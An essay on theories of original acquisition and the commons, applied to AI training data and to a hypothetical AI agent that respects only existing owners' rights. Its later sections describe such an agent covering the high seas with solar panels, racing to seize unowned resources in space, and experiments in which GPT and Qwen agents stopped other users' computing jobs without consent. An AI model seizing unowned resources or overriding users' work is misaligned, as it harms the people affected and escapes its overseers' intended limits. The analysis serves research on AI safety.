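Developers train AI language models on enormous collections of text, much of it copied from websites and books. Most of the text is recent enough to be under copyright, so it is not in the public domain even if it is available online. Scholars describe the material in three main ways.

Some say that AI companies treat training data as ownerless. Julie Cohen, in *The Biopolitical Public Domain* (2018), made this criticism about personal data in general, before the current models existed. She argues that companies describe the data as raw material that is there for the taking, when law and business practice make it so. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, in *Fair Learning* (2021), defend a narrower kind of free taking. They think a developer should generally be allowed to copy a work to learn the facts and ideas in it, because copyright has never covered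 those.

In *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023), Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth describe the material as a commons that developers draw on and should help to maintain, and they worry that AI models may damage it. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found some evidence of this in 2024. Activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites whose users had less access to it. Copying the old answers did not use them up, but people wrote fewer new ones.

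Benjamin Sobel, in *Artificial Intelligence's Fair Use Crisis* (2017), comes closer to treating the works used to train AI models as other people's property. He argues that a model trained on authors' style and expression may compete with those authors, so the fair use exception in American copyright law may not excuse the copying.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), a federal judge in California, William Alsup, had to decide whether the AI company Anthropic had infringed authors' copyright. It had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown away the paper. It had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning the ones the company had bought, but keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each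 book covered, to settle the claims over the pirated books.

Alsup treated the books as owned, but on his reading the authors' copyrights did not include a power to forbid training. Anyone with a lawful copy would be equally free to train on it, which makes the books rather like a res communis for this one use. Two days later another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm. But he thought that training without permission would usually be unlawful, since a model could flood the market with competing works. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive takes a middle course by letting companies copy works they can lawfully access for data analysis, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right.

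## What gives the first taker a right against everyone else?

Many philosophers have thought that a person could come to own a deer or a field by taking it first, without any legislation, whereas copyright exists because legislators created it. If they are right, a hunter who captures a deer puts everyone else under a duty to leave it alone, although none of them agreed to this and most have never heard of him. In Hohfeld's terms, he started with only a liberty to take the deer, yet by taking it he exercised a power to impose duties on everyone else.

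People cannot usually impose duties on one another just by deciding to. Van der Vossen, in *Imposing Duties and Original Appropriation*, notes that he cannot give you a duty to read his papers or meet him for coffee in this way. The seventeenth-century German jurist Samuel Pufendorf could not see how a mere bodily act, such as seizing a thing, could reduce other people's rights unless they consented. More than a century later, Immanuel Kant denied that "a unilateral will" could create new duties for other people.

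This objection is about authority, so generosity alone does not answer it. A man who fences a field might leave his neighbours plenty of land, or even pay them, and they could still ask what entitles him to order them off the field.

### Did the world begin with no owner, or with everyone as owner?

Each theory starts from an assumption about who owned the world before anyone divided it up. In a passage quoted by the libertarian writer George H. Smith, Pufendorf distinguished two possibilities. In a negative community, things lie open to everyone because nobody has yet assigned them to anyone. In a positive community, several people own things together, in the same way that one person owns a private thing.

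A traveller who finds a wild apple tree in a negative community may eat the apples, because nobody owns the tree. In a positive community he is only one of the tree's owners and needs the others' consent, just as one of three sisters who inherit an orchard together cannot fence off a third of it for herself without asking the other two.

Scholars disagree about which of these John Locke had in mind when he wrote that God gave the earth to mankind in common. Smith thinks he meant a negative community, because he denied that a taker needs the other commoners' consent. Locke did write that a person who takes more than he can use takes what "belongs to others", which sounds like joint ownership. On balance, though, the evidence supports Smith, because Locke contrasted the original common with the English commons of his day, which belonged to a country or parish by agreement. Nobody could enclose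 part of an English common without the consent of the other commoners.

Even if natural resources began without an owner, private property is harder to justify than Smith suggests. In a negative community the traveller wrongs nobody by picking an apple, but that does not oblige anyone else to leave it to him, just as in Hohfeld's shrimp salad example. A theory of first taking has to explain how the liberty to take something becomes a right against others. If the world began as a positive community, the theory must also explain what happened to the other owners' shares.

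### Did people agree to it?

Grotius and Pufendorf answered that the right comes from an agreement, at least a tacit one. Pufendorf reasoned that apples are useless to a person if anyone may snatch them from him, so people first agreed to leave each other whatever they had taken for their own use. As their numbers grew and they began to farm, they divided up the land as well, and agreed that anything left out of the division would go to the first occupant. On this account, one person's taking can bind everyone else because they had already accepted the duty to respect it.

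It is hard to believe that everyone agreed to give up common ownership. The English royalist Robert Filmer, quoted in course notes from Pomona College (2015), called it "a rare felicity" that everyone in the world should have done so at the same instant. He also asked how the agreement could bind later generations. If the earth is common, a child does not get her share from her parents, so they cannot give it away for her. Locke objected, more practically, that people would have starved if they had needed everyone's consent before eating.

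Calling the agreement tacit makes it more plausible but a weaker justification. Silence is some evidence of consent if a person knew about the proposal and could have refused it, but most people have never been in that position.

David Hume avoided the need for a single moment of agreement. In his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, people have always fought over possessions. At some point they lose more than they gain by fighting on, so each begins to leave the others' goods alone as long as the others do the same. This is a more plausible history, and it explains why newcomers might go along with the practice. But the practice protects whatever people happened to hold when the fighting stopped, including any slaves.

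Filmer's first objection also applies to modern treaties, since the United States has never agreed to the seabed rules in UNCLOS.

### Does labour make the difference?

In the *Second Treatise* (1689), Locke tried to explain how a person could come to own something without everyone else's agreement. He argued that each person owns himself and therefore his labour. Someone who gathers acorns mixes his labour with them, so nobody else can take the acorns without taking something of his. Locke added that the gatherer must leave "enough, and as good" for others, a condition now known as the Lockean proviso, and must not take more than he can use before it spoils.

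Locke asked whether acorns became the gatherer's when he digested them, ate them, boiled them, carried them home or picked them up. He thought that if picking them up did not make them his, nothing later could. This shows that the gatherer needs some right by the time he eats, but not that the right comes from labour. Even without a right based on labour, anyone who grabbed an acorn from his hand would be interfering with his body.

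Locke shares many examples with the Roman jurists, including wild animals and ocean fish. But he required less of hunters than Justinian did, since he thought that a man chasing a hare had already begun to own it. By that test, Lodowick Post had a good claim to the fox he was chasing when Pierson killed it in front of him.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked why mixing what I own with what I don't own should make me gain the second rather than lose the first. If he poured a can of his tomato juice into the sea, he would lose the juice without gaining the sea. The left-libertarian Hillel Steiner replied that a worker literally puts his own energy into the thing. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* notes that people also warm the air around them without coming to own it. A trapper can also capture a wild boar without putting energy into it, because his work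 goes into the trap.

Locke had a second argument, which does not depend on mixing. He estimated that an enclosed and cultivated acre produces at least ten times as much as an acre of common waste. A man who lives off ten enclosed acres, and would otherwise have needed a hundred wild ones, has in effect given ninety acres to mankind. (Vattel later used a similar comparison to justify settling on hunters' land.)

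The farmer leaves the other ninety acres to mankind only if he encloses no more than ten. Before money exists, he has reason to stop there, because a bigger harvest would rot and Locke's second condition forbids waste. Once there is money, he can enclose all hundred acres, sell the surplus and keep the coins, which do not spoil. Locke accepted this, arguing that people had consented to larger holdings when they tacitly agreed to value money. So for most of the property in his own society, he relied on the kind of agreement he had set out to do without.

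Locke's first condition, that a taker must leave enough and as good for others, is hard to meet when land is scarce. If there are ten plots and eleven families, the tenth family to take a plot leaves nothing for the eleventh, so it may not take one. But then the ninth family leaves only a plot that nobody is allowed to take, so it has not left enough either. Nozick saw that the same reasoning applies to each earlier family, back to the first, so the proviso, read strictly, forbids anyone to take land that will ever run out.

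One way to avoid this problem is to ask whether the eleventh family has as good a living, instead of as good a plot. Locke encouraged this reading by claiming that a day labourer in England was better fed, housed and clothed than a king in America. On this view, the labourer had no complaint about owning no land, because other people's farms had made him better off.

### Nozick's proviso and Cohen's objection

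Nozick adopted a version of this reading in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that, apart from corrections for past injustice, a person is entitled to what he justly took from the unowned world or received through voluntary transfers from people who were entitled to it. Later entitlements therefore depend on the first taking. Nozick considered a first taking just if it left nobody worse off than if the thing had stayed in common use. Under this rule, a person may not take over the only waterhole in a desert and charge what he likes.

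The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that this requirement is too weak. To illustrate, suppose A and B use the same land and each get 10 sacks of grain a year from it. A then takes all the land, organises the work better and pays B 10 sacks a year to work for him.

| What happens to the land | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays in common use | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A takes it first | 25 | 10 | 35 |
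| B takes it first | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| They divide the larger harvest equally | 17.5 | 17.5 | 35 |

Nozick's proviso allows A to take the land because B still has the 10 sacks he had under common use. But whether B loses anything, and how much, depends on the comparison. He has 15 sacks fewer than the 25 he would have had if he had taken the land first, and 7.5 fewer than the 17.5 he would have had under an equal split. If A gave B one more sack, B would be better off than under common use, even though A would still keep 14 of the 15 extra sacks.

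Treating the third row as the right comparison would be unfair to Nozick. A and B cannot both be first, and if each had to leave the other man as well off as that man would have been by taking the land himself, neither could take it. But the row does show that A's advantage may be due only to timing. Even if B were the better farmer and could have raised the harvest to 50 sacks, the proviso would still let A take the land and produce 35.

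The equal split is a more serious rival. If A and B had owned the land jointly from the beginning, either could have vetoed A's plan. The plan adds 15 sacks, and two equally stubborn owners might well agree to split them equally, leaving each with 10 plus 7.5, or 17.5. Nozick's comparison with common use therefore assumes a negative community, in which B has no veto to bargain with. Cohen objected that Nozick needed to argue for this starting point and had not.

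The comparison also counts only B's income. B used to decide when to plough, and now he works under A's orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on Nozick's account, private property seems only to produce welfare, rather than to give each person some independence.

Nozick was inconsistent about his baseline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism*, he sometimes asked only whether the whole system of private property leaves anyone worse off than common use would. Suppose A's fence reduces B's harvest from 10 sacks to 8, but B gets goods worth 4 sacks from other people's farms and workshops. B ends with 12, so the system has not harmed him and A owes him nothing. If we consider only A's act, A owes him 2 sacks. Judging the act alone suits Nozick's theory better, since under that theory the justice of a holding depends on the particular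 acts that produced it.

### What Nozick's defenders reply

One reply is that B could not have counted on his 10 sacks. When land is open to everyone, each user has a reason to take as much as possible before the others do. If A and B wear the soil out until it yields only 6 sacks each, B is 4 sacks better off working for A. The pollock in the Donut Hole disappeared in much the same way.

Another reply is that an owner who expects to keep the harvest has a reason to drain the fields and buy better seed. In ten years B's wage might be 15 sacks. If B could claim half of every improvement, A might never make any, and B might not get that wage.

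Both replies are good reasons to have some secure rights in land, but weaker reasons to give A all the gain. If A would have done the same work for 18 sacks, the other 7 are not needed as an incentive. The replies also don't favour the first taker in particular, since an auction would have produced an owner with a reason to look after the soil too.

The economist Israel Kirzner defended the first taker's right by arguing that whoever discovers a resource in effect creates it, and so owns it. This argument has some merit when nobody else would have found the resource. But if a rival would have found the same ore a year later, the discoverer has at most created the chance to use it a year earlier.

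Some libertarians drop the proviso. They hold that B never owned the land, so he loses nothing of his when A takes it, however badly off he is afterwards. This position is consistent, but it relies entirely on the assumption of negative community. It is also hard to defend in the case of a latecomer who finds that other people own all the ground he could stand on.

### Taking the land but paying for it

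That latecomer is central to Steiner's theory. He argues that a person with no right to be anywhere cannot really own himself, so anyone who thinks that all people own themselves must also give them equal claims to the natural world. Steiner, Michael Otsuka and Peter Vallentyne are among the best-known left-libertarians. Vallentyne (2012), in *Left-Libertarianism*, explains that left-libertarians and right-libertarians both believe in full self-ownership and in a power to acquire unowned things. Right-libertarians accept weak limits on that power or none, while left-libertarians accept egalitarian ones.

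In one version, which follows the nineteenth-century reformer Henry George, people keep what their labour adds but pay for the natural value of what they hold. Suppose A harvests 25 sacks a year and B harvests 10, and A's land would bring a rent of 9 sacks unimproved. A and B have equal claims to that rent, so A pays B 4.5 sacks, which leaves A with 20.5 and B with 14.5. B gets less than the 17.5 sacks he would get from an equal split of the harvest because he has no claim to what A's work added.

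Otsuka would instead divide natural resources so that people have equal opportunities for welfare. If B were disabled and needed more than A to live equally well, B would get the larger share.

Steiner's argument about standing room shows that everyone needs a place to be, but it doesn't establish the equal shares he derives from it. Loren Lomasky and Fabian Wendt require only that people have access to adequate resources. If 10 sacks are enough for B to live on and run his own life, their kind of proviso might let A keep everything else.

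The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions whether equal division is always fair. Two people washed up on an island together should probably halve it. But if one arrived years earlier and has cultivated two-thirds of it, leaving more than enough for the other, the latecomer's demand for half looks unjust. This is a good objection to dividing the land but a weaker one to charging rent, because the latecomer would get a share of the bare land's value and none of the crops.

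It is harder to say who sets the rent and who gets a share. When a third person, C, arrives, each claim falls to 3 sacks, so A now pays 6 sacks in total and B's income drops to 13. A cannot set these figures alone, just as he could not make himself the owner alone.

### Ownership that is only provisional

Kant thought that the first taker could not settle ownership alone. He accepted that people must be able to take and keep things, since it would be an affront to human agency if usable objects had to lie unused. But taking a thing affects everyone else, so he held that the taker's claim stays provisional until a common legal order confirms it on terms fair to all. He also held that people who make such claims have a duty to enter that order.

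Modern Kantians give three reasons why private claims are not enough, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

- Without a judge, there may be no answer to the question of where one person's field ends and the next begins.
- A person who creates duties for others at will is placing himself above them.
- Nobody has to respect other people's property while he has no assurance that they will respect his.

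It is unclear whether a provisional right places any duty on others. On one reading, the taker is free to use the field but nobody has a duty to keep off it, so he has no more than he started with. Yet Kant also called provisional acquisition true acquisition, which suggests that others do have some duty. If so, one person's act can bind others after all, at least for a while.

Van der Vossen disputes the premise that binding others without their consent is always suspect. If Andy stops shaving his head and grows his hair, Beth acquires a duty not to touch it. If he withdraws permission he once gave her to touch him, she acquires another duty, but nobody would call Andy her ruler in either case. Growing his hair changes a fact to which her existing duty applies, and withdrawing permission reactivates a duty she already had. Van der Vossen thinks that taking property can work in a similar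 way, because everyone already has a natural right to own property.

He is right that such duties can be harmless. But Beth already had a duty not to touch Andy's body, and his hair is part of his body. A field is not part of anyone's body, so treating it the same way requires assuming that everyone already had a duty to respect fields that others had taken in the right way. Locke, Nozick and Steiner disagree about what the right way is.

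Van der Vossen notes that a person who takes shelter somewhere gets only something like a right to use the place while he stays. Under the use rights described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first person to plant an orchard could stop others from damaging the trees but not from walking between them, and he could not sell the ground. Roman law gave a similar right to someone who built a hut on the shore.

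The case for going further, to full ownership, is practical. A stranger cannot easily tell which uses would disturb the planter, but anyone can follow the rule "if it is not yours, keep off", although it also excludes harmless walkers. The rule's simplicity seems a good reason for a community to adopt full ownership, but the community would have to weigh that reason, because planting alone does not make the planter a full owner.

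Kant's argument also applies to states. A US law may express the common will of Americans, but for everyone else it is one party's decision. If a unilateral will cannot bind others, an American permit cannot give a seabed miner a right against the Chinese, a limit the US government accepts.

### Which theory supports which legal category?

None of these philosophers was trying to justify the three legal categories as they now stand, so the matches are rough.

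| Theory | Category it best supports | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit agreement (Pufendorf) | Res nullius, because people agreed to give whatever was left over to the first occupant | He excluded the open ocean, which is ample for everyone and which no nation could guard |
| Labour (Locke) | Res communis, because the fisherman owns the fish and the sea stays common | He let farmers acquire the common land itself, as well as its products |
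| No one worse off (Nozick) | Res nullius | The law does not ask whether a capture leaves other people worse off |
| Fair shares (the left-libertarians) | Common heritage of mankind, because the taker pays everyone else | They let people take first and pay afterwards, but a seabed miner needs a contract first |
| Provisional acquisition (Kant) | Common heritage of mankind, because secure title needs a common authority | The International Seabed Authority cannot bind states that have not joined UNCLOS |

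Pufendorf's negative and positive communities do not match the legal categories exactly. Things in a negative community, such as wild deer, are open to all because nobody has assigned them yet, though somebody still could. The high seas are equally open, but nobody may acquire them. Deep seabed minerals are closer to a positive community, since UNCLOS vests the rights to them in mankind as a whole, but no person or state can demand a share as a co-owner could.

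The philosophers' arguments also differ from the common heritage of mankind because they do not stop at national borders. *Two Ways of Theorizing 'Collective Ownership of the Earth'* (2018) discusses the philosopher Mathias Risse, who revived Grotius's idea that the earth originally belonged to everyone. Risse argues that any division of property or territory is unjust if it does not give everyone in the world an equal opportunity to meet their basic needs. In *Theorising from the global standpoint*, Huber (2017) prefers Kant's version of the idea because Grotius's lends itself to treating global problems as questions of how to divide up the world.

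On Risse's view, an oil-rich country might owe something to a poor one for the oil under its own soil. A left-libertarian would probably agree, since nobody's labour put the oil there. UNCLOS, by contrast, leaves each country its own oilfields.

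## What would an AI that respects only existing owners' rights treat as free to take?

Locke, Nozick and Kant disagreed about how a person comes to own something, but all three required more of a taker than leaving other people's property alone. Developers could require no more than that of an AI agent, a system that can act on its own through computers or machines. The agent could then do anything to pursue its goal except infringe a present holder's rights without that holder's consent. For now, "holders" means only people who own the thing in question or whose bodies the act would affect. This agent would not steal a car or injure the driver, but its rule would not limit what it does to a thing that has no owner.

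### Boundaries as a rule for AI

Some AI safety researchers have proposed rules that come close to this one. Andrew Critch, quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, defines a boundary as "the approximate causal separation of regions" in physical space or in an abstract space such as cyberspace. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and a national border. David "davidad" Dalrymple wanted to use the idea to give advanced AI a limited task, to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which he thought much less ambitious than teaching an AI everything that people value.

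Neither Dalrymple nor Critch describes exactly the agent imagined here. Dalrymple is mainly concerned with people's bodies and autonomy, not with who holds title to what. Critch says he does not mean just any social norm, so a property line that exists only in a land register might not count as a boundary, though a fence would. But Dalrymple does treat consent in a similar way. In his example, a patient agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour, and an AI that protected skin but could not recognise consent would stop the operation.

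In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, the questioner suggests that protecting boundaries would not be enough for safety, and that people would probably have to specify some things separately, such as "clean water" and "clean air". Dalrymple agrees. Air and running water are the first two things on Marcian's list of what is common to all, so a rule that protects individuals' boundaries leaves out much the same things as a rule that protects owners' rights.

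The agent's rule gives the air some protection, because poisoned air injures people's lungs, but it is hard to decide how much pollution counts as a violation. A commenter on the dialogue asks whether the carbon dioxide in his own breath would violate somebody's boundary. If every trace counts, nobody may breathe out without everyone else's consent. If only a provable injury to a particular person counts, a thousand factories can together foul the air without any one of them infringing anyone's rights.

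### Seven things the agent might take

The table compares the law with the agent's rule, assuming that the agent looks for owners in the obvious places, such as official registers.

| Thing | The law's answer | The agent's answer | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wild fish in the open sea | Anyone may catch and keep it, within any catch limits | Free to take, like every other fish | Catch limits do not protect an owner |
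| The sea itself | Everyone may use it, but nobody may acquire it | Free to occupy | It reads "no owner" as "may be owned" |
| A seabed nodule | UNCLOS requires a contract with the Authority; the United States requires only its own permit from Americans | Free to take without either | It does not count mankind as an owner |
| A temple in ancient Rome | Nobody may own it or put it to private use | Free to pull down for the stone | It reads "no owner" as "may be owned" |
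| An old wreck | The owner keeps title unless there is proof of abandonment | Free to take if no owner turns up | It fails to recognise an owner |
| Inhabited land missing from the register | The inhabitants may own it under their own customs, as in Australia | Free to build on | It fails to recognise an owner |
| Lunar ice | Nobody may own the Moon, and lawyers disagree about the ice | Free to take, down to the last tonne | The law's limits protect other users, not an owner |

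The agent is right that nobody owns the sea or a Roman temple, but wrong to infer that it may take them for itself. More information would not correct this mistake, since the agent could know everything about Roman temples and still take their stone. It would leave most modern temples alone because a congregation or a trust owns them. But it would have no reason to spare a rare wild bird that conservation law protects and nobody owns.

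The agent could take the high seas without claiming to own them. Suppose it lays one square kilometre of floating solar panels there and doubles the area every year. After 28 years it would have enough panels to cover all of the high seas, about 230 million square kilometres. UNCLOS would treat any claim to that water as invalid, but the panels would still be there. The agent's rule would stop it only if the panels damaged something somebody owned, for instance by changing the weather over a farm.

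An agent that takes the wreck or the inhabited land fails by its own standard, because each has an owner whose rights it means to respect. If it had checked only official titles to the Murray Islands in 1982, it would have missed the Meriam people's rights to the land, as Queensland did. Better information would help, but the agent also needs a rule for cases of doubt. Admiralty courts presume that a wreck still has an owner. If the agent instead treats a thing as free whenever it has not found an owner, it can take more by searching less carefully.

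Neither error explains why the AI and the law differ over fish. The law also lets whoever catches a fish keep it, but it limits the total catch so that some fish are left to breed.

### Does everyone already hold a right to the sea?

A defender of the agent could reply that the table defines existing rights too narrowly. Everyone is free to sail the sea, and UNCLOS vests the seabed minerals in mankind. If these count as existing rights, the agent must respect them too.

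This reply partly succeeds for the sea. A bare liberty would not be enough, because it binds nobody else, but the law often adds a claim against obstruction. A Roman fisherman could sue for insult if someone barred him from the shore, and under UNCLOS states must show due regard for one another's use of the high seas. An agent that respected such claims could not cover the ocean with solar panels. It could still catch the last tuna, since no fisherman has a right that others leave fish for him. It would also not have to leave any for people not yet born, because they are not existing rights-holders.

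Consent is also a problem, because if eight billion people each hold a right in the air, the agent needs permission from all of them before it can light a furnace. Somebody therefore has to be able to consent on everyone's behalf. Locke made the same objection to requiring everyone's consent for gathering food.

An agent that accepted mankind's title to the seabed nodules could ask the International Seabed Authority, which acts for mankind and gives consent by contract. It would also have to decide whether the United States is right to deny that this title binds states outside the Law of the Sea Convention. The Moon has no such body, and the Outer Space Treaty gives nobody title to its ice. Treating mankind as an owner does not protect the temple either. Gaius wrote that temples belong to nobody, and Roman law kept them from private use without giving them an owner, so the agent would find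 nobody whose consent it needed.

The reply therefore improves some of the agent's answers, but only if the agent learns much more than who owns what. It must also know which claims the law attaches to common things, who holds those claims and who may waive them.

### Who would own what the AI takes?

Today's AI systems cannot own anything they take. Salib and Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that these systems are themselves the property of the companies that create them. Slaves were also property in Roman law, and a boar caught by a slave belonged to his master. Gaius wrote that people acquire things through those in their power, and that a slave can have nothing of his own.

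When one person owned a slave and another had the use of him, the jurists also gave the user whatever the slave earned by his work or with the user's property, and gave the owner the rest. A developer that owns an AI and a customer who hires it are in a similar position, though today their contract would probably settle who gets what the AI acquires. Modern law could reach the same result without comparing the AI to a slave, by treating it as a tool. For example, a hunter owns the boar in his trap even if he was asleep when it was caught, because he set the trap in order to own what it caught.

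An AI with no owner or operator is a harder case. Javolenus, a jurist active around the year 100, held that a promise to an abandoned slave had no legal effect, because there was no master to benefit. By the same reasoning, an ownerless AI would acquire for nobody. Any fish it caught would still be a res nullius, so another agent that respects only existing owners' rights could take the whole catch.

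Under the Roman rule, whatever an AI took would belong to its owner, which would multiply the owner's reach. A Roman master could be first to take something only where he had a slave to send, whereas a company with a million agents could be first in a great many places at once.

### An agent that follows the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose a different kind of agent, one that would serve its user loyally but refuse to break the law on the user's behalf. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would harm its user too much. They propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them any rights. An AI could then have a duty to leave a wreck alone even though it could not own one. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines whether a legal system can impose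 duties on something that is not a legal person, using Spanish law as a comparison.

An agent that followed the whole law would do better in most of the table's cases. It would observe catch limits, leave the temple standing and presume that the wreck had an owner. But O'Keefe and his co-authors are unsure which laws such an agent should follow, and they give central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs) much higher priority than "more niche areas". Laws against theft and property damage are central, while rules on fishing quotas and seabed contracts are probably niche. An agent that followed only the central laws might therefore treat unowned things much as the owner-respecting agent does.

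The agent also has to know what the law is. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting it rely on its own reading of the law, which might lead it to very unorthodox conclusions, or having it predict what a court would decide. They acknowledge that prediction is difficult for questions unlikely to reach a court, as title to lunar ice has been so far. For the nodules, the agent must also choose a legal system, since a German court and an American one might give different answers.

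Following the law protects people from an AI's mistakes about ownership, but it doesn't protect them when the law itself is wrong, as it was about inhabited land in Australia. An agent in Sydney in 1890 that predicted the courts correctly would have treated Aboriginal land as the Crown's, because the Privy Council had said so the year before. An agent that respected existing owners' rights could have done better if it had asked the inhabitants who owned the land and believed their answer.

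### AIs as owners

Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs at least as capable as people should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs. They fear that if an AI's goals differ from its makers', each side will expect the other to attack and so try to attack first. Trade would give both sides a reason to keep the peace, but only if the AI can keep what it earns.

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 AXRP interview, Assadi, of the AI company Mechanize, makes a related argument that does not require AIs to want anything from human workers. He thinks AIs that own property will hesitate to rob people because any of those AIs could be robbed next. He says part of the reason the other 49 American states do not divide up Alaska's property, worth about a trillion dollars, is that nobody would feel their own property was safe afterwards.

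The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that AIs could deny rights to people who no longer produce anything useful. Assadi replies that today's best AI will be obsolete one day, so it has reason to oppose that rule. This is a fair answer if AIs keep improving and the older ones still have some power when it matters.

Even if Assadi is right, his argument applies only to things that already have owners. Nobody's title becomes less secure when an AI takes an unowned asteroid, so the fear that its own property will be taken next gives the AI no reason to leave the asteroid alone. Giving AIs property rights would also remove the obstacle that the Roman rule created, because an AI could then become the first owner of what it took.

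A property system protects those it recognises as owners, and Assadi's historical examples again raise the problem of who is recognised. He accepts that British settlers in Tasmania came close to taking everything from the people there, and explains this partly by the enormous gap in technology and partly by the two peoples never having belonged to the same property system. He also describes Thomas Jefferson's plan to teach Native Americans modern farming, after which they might need perhaps a tenth of their land and the United States could take the rest. Assadi calls the plan economically rational without calling it just. Its reasoning is the same as Vattel's argument about hunters, and an AI that used land more productively than people do could use that argument against human farmers.

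### The race for what nobody owns

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that advanced AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and that whoever was ahead could use the lead to seize unclaimed resources. In one of their examples, a country or company builds huge solar farms on the high seas or in space, where it would be hard to dislodge even if its legal position were doubtful.

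Space offers much more than the sea, since less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches the Earth. A country that captured even a small share of the rest could outgrow all the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that it could dominate them without fighting anyone or even making anyone poorer in absolute terms. Its expansion would therefore satisfy both Nozick's proviso and the owner-respecting agent's rule. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds that it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the Outer Space Treaty.

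For comparison, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Russia's fiftyfold growth in territory between the mid-1500s and 1900. The example shows how long an early lead can last, but people already lived on much of that land, so it is a poor model for taking unowned things. Their timetable is also speculative, but the legal gap does not depend on it, because those most willing to take first would still have an advantage in a slower race.

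### What experiments have tested

No published experiment appears to have directly tested how AI models classify unowned things, for example by asking them which of the seven cases above are free to take. The closest work studies how AI agents share a limited resource.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested five models in 77 scenarios across four settings. They compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one setting, between four and sixteen researchers gave their agents queues of computing jobs that all drew on one overnight budget, which was always too small. In one scenario, four users wanted 288 million tokens (the units in which AI companies measure text) from a budget of 100 million.

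The experimenters scored each run by the value of the finished jobs, as a share of the best possible result.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that could not | 7% | 2% |

GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent, on average between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Sonnet 5 judged whether users had consented, and the experimenters did not check its judgments against human judgments.

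The jobs belonged to particular users, but the budget was common to all of them. The Opus 5 agents left other users' jobs alone, as the owner-respecting agent would, and achieved less than half of what a single agent serving all the users achieved. In the larger teams, many agents never acted and much of the budget went on jobs that nobody finished, so restraint was probably not the main reason for the shortfall. The agents still needed a way to divide the budget, even if they respected each user's jobs. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first, Claude teams serving four or eight users did better than the single agent.

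*Social Priors* (2026) uses a test that is closer to the law's own examples. Five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, and whatever is left then doubles, up to 100 tons. If each takes 10 tons a month, the lake keeps refilling and each agent catches 120 tons in a year. If they empty it in the first month, each gets 20 tons and the fishing ends. An agent that respects only owners' rights could take either course, since nobody owns the fish, and only its interest in future catches would keep it from emptying the lake. The experimenters found that replacing one of the five with a more or less cooperative agent changed the outcome for the whole group. But the rules of the game let every agent fish, so the catches cannot show whether a model thinks the fish are unowned or thinks it would be free to drain the lake.
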